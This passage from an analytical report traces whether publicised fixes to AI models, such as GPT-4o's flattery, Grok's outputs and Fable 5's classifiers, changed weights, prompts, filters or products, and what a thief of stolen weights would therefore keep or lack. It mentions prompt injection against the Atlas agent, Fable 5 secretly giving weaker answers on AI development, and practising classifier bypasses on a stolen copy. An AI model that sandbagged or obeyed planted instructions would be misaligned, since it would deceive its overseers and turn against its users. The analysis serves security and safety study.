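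An outsider could have learned more by testing chatgpt-4o-latest, the API name that tracked ChatGPT's version. They could have sent it the same personal questions with each of the two extracted prompts and with neither, before and after the rollback. If the flattery appeared without either prompt and fell after OpenAI restored the old checkpoint, the weights would have been the likely cause. The tester would have had only a few days to collect the first answers, and would have had to assume that the API added no hidden prompt of its own.

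OpenAI restored the earlier weights, which is good evidence that it believed the fault was in the weights they replaced. Its explanation of what caused the fault is less certain, because OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the ratings signal.

### Three grades of confidence

Each fix can have one of three grades, according to the best evidence about which layer changed.

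| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by the developer | The developer identifies the component it changed | Anthropic's repair of the caching bug in Claude Code |
| Inferred from tests | Someone outside compares outputs while keeping the other layers the same, or nearly so | R1's political refusals, which persist in a private copy (a launch behaviour, not a fix) |
| Unknown | The behaviour changed, but the evidence fits several layers | The 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected |

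The location of a fault and the location of its fix need separate grades. For GPT-4o, the fix is confirmed to have been made first in the prompt and then in the weights. The fault is also confirmed to have been in the weights, because a company's considered postmortem is stronger evidence than an employee's remark made during the repair. This grade covers only the layer, so it does not confirm that the reward signals caused the fault.

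"Confirmed" means the developer has said so, which may not be proof. xAI said that old prompt instructions triggered Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025, but a company may prefer to blame a few lines of text rather than its training. If independent tests contradict a developer's account, the fix's label should change to "unknown" until someone explains the difference.

A fix's grade can also go up. We don't yet know whether training removed the habits behind the style rules that Anthropic dropped from Opus 4.7's prompt, but anyone who compared Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 over the API could raise the grade to "inferred from tests".

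## What a stolen copy of the weights has, lacks and never had

Once we know which layer each fix changed, we can work out what a thief who took only the weights would have. The table below lists 38 fixes from the earlier sections, grouped by the layer the developer changed. It omits safeguards that came with a launch, prompt lines that may date from before a release, and changes that outsiders detected without learning their purpose. It does include two borderline cases. OpenAI probably wrote the Codex instruction about goblins before it released GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's September filter came with a new model.

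"Confirmed" means the developer has identified the layer of both the fault and the fix. "Fix only" means it has identified only the layer it changed, and "unknown" means it has identified neither. The last column gives the effect of that one fix on a copy:

- "Date decides" means the copy has the fix only if the thief took the weights afterwards.
- "Keeps fault" means the fault is in the weights and the fix is not.
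- "Neither" means both were outside the weights.

| Fault | Layer of fault | Layer of fix | Date of fix | Confidence | Stolen copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's AI characters refuse harmless requests and repeat stock phrases | Weights | Weights | After July 2024 | Confirmed | Date decides |
| GPT-4o flatters users | Weights | Weights (rollback) | 28–29 April 2025 | Confirmed | Date decides |
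| o4-mini triggers more content flags | Weights, probably | Weights (rollback) | June 2025 | Fix only | Date decides |
| GPT-5 Instant mishandles distress | Weights | Weights | 3 October 2025 | Confirmed | Date decides |
| GPT-5.3 Instant uses teaser phrases | Weights, probably | Weights, probably | March 2026 | Unknown | Date decides, probably |
| GPT models mention goblins | Weights | Weights of later models | By April 2026 | Confirmed | Date decides |
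| GPT-4o flatters users | Weights | System prompt | 27 April 2025 | Confirmed | Keeps fault |
| Grok brings up "white genocide" | System prompt, probably | System prompt, probably | May 2025 | Unknown | Neither, probably |
| Grok 4 looks up Musk's opinions | Weights | System prompt | July 2025 | Confirmed | Keeps fault |
| Grok 4 takes its surname from a web meme | Weights and web search | System prompt | July 2025 | Confirmed | Keeps fault |
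| Haiku 4.5 may apologise to people who insult it | Not stated | System prompt | November 2025 | Fix only | Unclear |
| GPT-5.4 mentions goblins | Weights and system prompt | System prompt (Nerdy withdrawn) | March 2026 | Confirmed | Keeps fault |
| GPT-5.5 mentions goblins in Codex | Weights | System prompt | By April 2026 | Confirmed | Keeps fault |
| Claude Code does worse under word limits | System prompt | System prompt | 20 April 2026 | Confirmed | Neither |
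| Opus 4.6 may ask needless questions | Not stated | System prompt | By November 2026 | Fix only | Unclear |
| Haiku 4.5 may give a wrong dose for a child | Not stated | System prompt | November 2026 | Fix only | Unclear |
| Haiku 4.5 lacks news of Fable 5's suspension | Weights | System prompt | By November 2026 | Confirmed | Keeps fault |
| Grok undresses people in photographs | Weights, probably | Classifier, probably | January 2026 | Unknown | Keeps fault, probably |
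| Fable 5 secretly gives weaker answers on AI development | Changes made as the model runs | Fallback | June 2026 | Confirmed | Neither |
| Fable 5 finds vulnerabilities despite its filter | Weights and classifier | Classifier | 30 June 2026 | Confirmed | Keeps fault |
| Fable 5 blocks harmless biology | Classifier | Classifier | 7 August 2026 | Confirmed | Neither |
| Flagged biology questions get weaker answers | Fallback | Fallback | By August 2026 | Confirmed | Neither |
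| Fable 5 blocks harmless security work | Classifier | Classifier | 1 September 2026 | Confirmed | Neither |
| GPT-5.4 has a bug in handling images | Image encoder | Image encoder | March 2026 | Confirmed | Unclear |
| Bing's chatbot turns hostile in long chats | Weights, probably | Product (turn limit) | February 2023 | Fix only | Keeps fault, probably |
| Bing's chats are too short | Product | Product | February–March 2023 | Confirmed | Neither |
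| Gemini draws inaccurate historical pictures | Unclear | Product (feature off) | February 2024 | Fix only | Unclear |
| ChatGPT mishandles distress | Weights | Product (routing, hotlines, reminders) | September–October 2025 | Confirmed | Keeps fault |
| Character.AI endangers teenagers, according to lawsuits | Not stated | Product (age limit) | November 2025 | Fix only | Unclear |
| Grok undresses people in photographs | Weights, probably | Product (limits by subscription and place) | January 2026 | Fix only | Keeps fault, probably |
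| Grok's own service makes sexual content | Weights, probably | Product (British limits) | January–October 2026 | Fix only | Keeps fault, probably |
| Claude Code reasons too little | Product | Product | 7 April 2026 | Confirmed | Neither |
| Claude Code loses its earlier reasoning | Product | Product | 10 April 2026 | Confirmed | Neither |
| Fable 5 finds vulnerabilities despite its filter | Weights and classifier | Product (access suspended) | 12 June 2026 | Confirmed | Keeps fault |
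| Gemini draws inaccurate historical pictures | Unclear | Weights and product | August 2024 | Fix only | Unclear |
| Grok posts antisemitic replies | System prompt and product | System prompt and product | July 2025 | Confirmed | Neither |
| The Atlas agent obeys planted instructions | Weights | Weights and other layers | December 2025 | Confirmed | Date decides, in part |
| ChatGPT misses signs of danger across chats | Weights and product | Weights and product | May 2026 | Confirmed | Date decides, in part |

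None of the 38 has the middle grade, "inferred from tests", because outsiders can rarely hold the other layers still while they test one. Counting the probable cases with the rest gives these totals:

| Layer of fix | Fixes | Date decides | Keeps fault | Neither | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System prompt | 11 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Classifier or fallback | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
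| Attached component | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| More than one layer | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 38 | 8 | 13 | 10 | 7 |

The date of the theft matters for only eight of the fixes, and only partly for two of those. But several faults have more than one row, and whether a copy still has the fault depends on all of them. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, has one row for the prompt patch and another for the rollback. A copy taken on 30 April 2025 would lack the patch but wouldn't need it, because OpenAI had by then restored the earlier weights.

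These are disclosed cases, not a representative sample. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 25 of the 38, largely because they publish more about their repairs. Anthropic has no fixes in the weights row, probably because its rule is to give new weights a new name, while its dated prompts make even small edits easy to find. The totals also depend on what counts as one fix. Meta's characters count as one, although Meta released seven versions after the first. Counting each of those versions separately would raise the total for weights from 6 to 12, above the total for the system prompt.

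### Five copies on five dates

The thefts in this section are invented. RAND (2024) reported at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was a Meta model in 2023 and the second a Mistral model in early 2024. No leading developer appears to have publicly confirmed a theft of its frontier weights since then.

A thief who copied GPT-4o on 26 April 2025 would keep the flattering update, because neither the prompt patch nor the rollback would reach the copy. After the episode, OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over personality or reliability problems, even when it could not measure them perfectly. These changes affect which weights OpenAI releases next, so the thief would benefit from them only by stealing a later version.

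Someone who copied ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model in September 2025 would lack the October retraining, which greatly raised the model's scores on OpenAI's mental health tests. OpenAI also found the October version stayed safer in long conversations where users asked for self-harm instructions.

OpenAI was also preparing a fix outside the weights that September. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published on 2 September, set out plans to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models and to introduce parental controls within a month. By 28 September the company was testing the routing. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it worked message by message and that each switch was temporary. A user in distress could therefore get an answer from a more careful model even though the default model's weights had not changed.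 The thief would have only the default model and could not route messages to another.

OpenAI suppressed GPT-5.5's goblins in Codex with a line in the prompt. A stolen copy would therefore keep the habit whether it was taken at launch or months later, unless OpenAI had changed the weights by then. The thief could copy the instruction, though. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub as part of making Codex's command-line program open source. The line about goblins appears in it twice.

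A thief who copied the weights of Claude Fable 5 on 10 June 2026, the day after its launch, would get the same file as one who copied those of Claude Mythos 5. The file would not include the classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems, so the copy would handle the cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests that Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8. The model was unusually strong in these subjects. In one test, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task, Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy.

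None of Anthropic's later fixes would change the stolen copy. It would keep working after Anthropic suspended the product for everyone else on 12 June, and it would run without the new classifiers of 30 June and 7 August. The copy would keep its training to decline some dangerous requests. But Anthropic looks for misuse by analysing its own traffic, which would not include the thief's requests.

The fifth example is less certain. If a thief had copied Grok's weights on 8 July 2025, while the chatbot was posting antisemitic replies, the copy would have neither the fault nor the fix, by xAI's account. The company said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*.

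Others suspected that the weights had contributed. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics and machine learning at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that the posts did not surprise him, because developers first train language models on unfiltered internet text. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also judged that Grok's training had probably played a role. According to Engadget, Musk first explained that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A model learns much of its compliance in training, so that explanation fits a fault in the weights at least as well as one in the prompt.

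xAI's first repair doesn't settle the matter either. According to NPR, on 8 July the company deleted an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Its later account blamed three other lines. Someone with the copy could test xAI's explanation by running the weights with each set of lines and with none. If the hateful replies appeared only with the three lines, xAI would be right about the trigger.

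### What else an intruder might take

All five examples assume that the thief takes only the weights. RAND's 2024 study concentrates on weights because they are nearly enough by themselves. A thief avoids the expense of training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. According to RAND, someone with the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The architecture is the structure of the model before training, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights file.

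RAND's study treats source code and training data as important but outside its scope. An intruder with wide access could take those too, and a system prompt would be among the easiest things to steal. Claude 4's 23,000-token prompt would fill roughly 100 kilobytes. RAND estimates that a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which is at least ten million times as much. A transfer of that size is easier to notice and block. Developers can also run most services without letting staff read the whole weights file, but product engineers probably need to read the product's prompts and code.

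An intruder might also take a classifier, perhaps to practise getting past it rather than to use it as a filter. This could weaken the developer's live product, because the attacker could practise on a private copy without risking an account ban and then try whatever worked on the product itself.

The date of the theft would also matter less if the intruder had access to the developer's storage. They could choose any checkpoint stored there, so the date would determine only the newest version available. They might prefer a helpful-only version, which lacks the safeguards that the public model has in its weights.

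*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines the theft of know-how, including training methods and harness designs. Working with 20 experts, the researchers identified 44 ways it could leak. Know-how is hard to guard because it is scattered across code, documents and people's memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to pass on in casual conversation. The researchers note that a company might reasonably protect its weights more strongly than its know-how, so an intruder may find the know-how easier to get.

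A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen method. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the method can, however, improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The same is true of the methods behind fixes. A thief with a September copy of GPT-5 who also obtained OpenAI's guides and training data for the October update could try to repeat the retraining. The resulting model would probably behave much like OpenAI's version, although its weights would differ.

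A competitor can also imitate a model without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers. Anthropic says it has identified large-scale attempts to train competing models this way on Claude's answers. Because prompts and filters have already shaped those answers, the imitation can pick up fixes that a stolen copy would lack. Training data collected from Codex's answers, for instance, would contain few mentions of goblins, because OpenAI's instruction had already removed most of them.

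### What a holder could rebuild

Prompts are easy to rebuild if the developer has published them. Anthropic publishes its core chat prompts, and xAI posts Grok's on GitHub. The holder of an older Claude model could paste in the notice about Fable 5's suspension, which Willison (2026) reproduces, to give the copy information about an event that happened after its training. A long prompt makes each conversation more expensive, but by RAND's estimate, reading 23,000 tokens would cost less than 12 cents, and storing the processed text for reuse would reduce that. Unpublished instructions are harder to recover, because a copy run alone has no prompt to extract.

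Someone with a stolen copy could write a harness or use an open-source one, such as the Codex command-line program. Developers' postmortems may help. For example, a programmer could learn from Anthropic's explanation of the problems in Claude Code to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history.

A substitute classifier would take more work. Anthropic has published its method, and the holder would have the main model's activations, which a probe needs. But someone would still have to write the rules, generate and check examples, and fine-tune a second model. Testing would probably take the most work, since outside attackers spent 1,736 hours on Anthropic's final design. The substitute would still lack Anthropic's fix for the bypass that Amazon found, unless the builder knew the bypass technique and trained against it.

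Computing power may be a minor part of the cost of repeating a retraining fix. Meta's run on a 70-billion-parameter model used 256 H100 processors for one to two days, which would cost about $18,000 to $37,000 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. A frontier model would need more computing power. But OpenAI also had more than 170 clinicians helping with its work on distress, and a thief could not easily hire them to repair a stolen model.

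The incentive to rebuild depends on who holds the copy. A criminal group using a model for its own attacks has no reason to add a filter against cyberattacks. A company or government offering the copy to the public would face many of the same complaints as the original developer, and might build its own prompts, filters and age checks.

### Downloaded models as a comparison

Outsiders can't watch what happens to a stolen model, but they can watch what happens to weights that developers publish. If a developer later corrects a fault, it can release a new version and ask people to switch, but it can't alter the files they already have. In discussing safety, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that developers can't recall open weights after releasing them and that people can use them where nobody is monitoring. RAND similarly concludes,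 about security, that there is no longer any value in protecting particular copies of a model that is already public.

Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute applied the idea to GPT-4o, saying after the rollback that "if this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back". He was mostly right. If GPT-4o had been open, OpenAI could have republished the earlier version, and many users would have gone back to it, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn the flattering version from anyone who wanted to keep it.

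Private copies of DeepSeek's R1 likewise kept the political replies it was trained to give, but not the filter on DeepSeek's website. An open model can still change for people who use it through a hosting company, and most of the suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found suggest that this happens. Those changes did not affect the files on users' own machines.

People who downloaded an open model legally can download its replacement, along with documentation and advice on how to run it, whereas a thief has to break in again or build the correction independently.

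A fix in the weights may not last once someone else has the file, because further training can remove refusals, as OpenAI warned when it released gpt-oss in 2025. Researchers are looking for more durable safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pre-training data. The resulting models resisted later training on that subject far better than models with safeguards added afterwards, but they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. A developer could not quickly repair a released model this way, because it would have to repeat the pre-training. Every copy taken before then would still contain the knowledge.

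### Whether the missing fixes matter to a thief

Most of the 38 fixes in the table are irrelevant to a thief with a specific harmful purpose. They concern style (such as GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins), reliability, the welfare of users, or filters that blocked harmless questions. Only five restrict something a person might steal a model to do. Two of these dealt with Fable 5's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and three with Grok's sexual images.

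Retraining can change several kinds of behaviour at once. The October 2025 update to GPT-5 was meant to help people in distress, but OpenAI also recorded fewer unsafe answers to jailbreaks. The unsafe share fell from 7.4% to 4.3% for prompts about non-violent crime, and from 5.8% to 3.2% for prompts about violence. On a separate test of requests for help with violent wrongdoing, the share of acceptable answers rose from 78.2% to 83.4%. A copy of the weights from September would therefore be slightly easier to misuse than one from October, but the difference would matter little to a holder willing to train the refusals away.

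Reliability also matters to a thief who wants to use the model. Suppose someone stole the weights behind the Atlas agent before the December 2025 update and let the copy manage their inbox. Anyone who emailed it hidden instructions might be able to take control of it and use it against the thief. OpenAI's update made such attacks on its own customers harder, but the stolen copy wouldn't receive it.

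More importantly, a list of the fixes missing from a stolen copy leaves out many safeguards against misuse, because they were part of the original release. Fable 5's classifiers were in place at launch, so a copy made on the first day would already have lacked them. OpenAI says it may explore whether methods like its safety summaries could help with biology and cybersecurity, and those summaries would also be in the product, not the weights.

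A harmless fault could help the developer recognize a stolen copy. If an unfamiliar chatbot kept bringing up goblins, raccoons and pigeons, OpenAI would have a reason to compare its answers with GPT-5.5's. The habit alone wouldn't prove theft, since another company might have trained its model on text that GPT-5.5 wrote.
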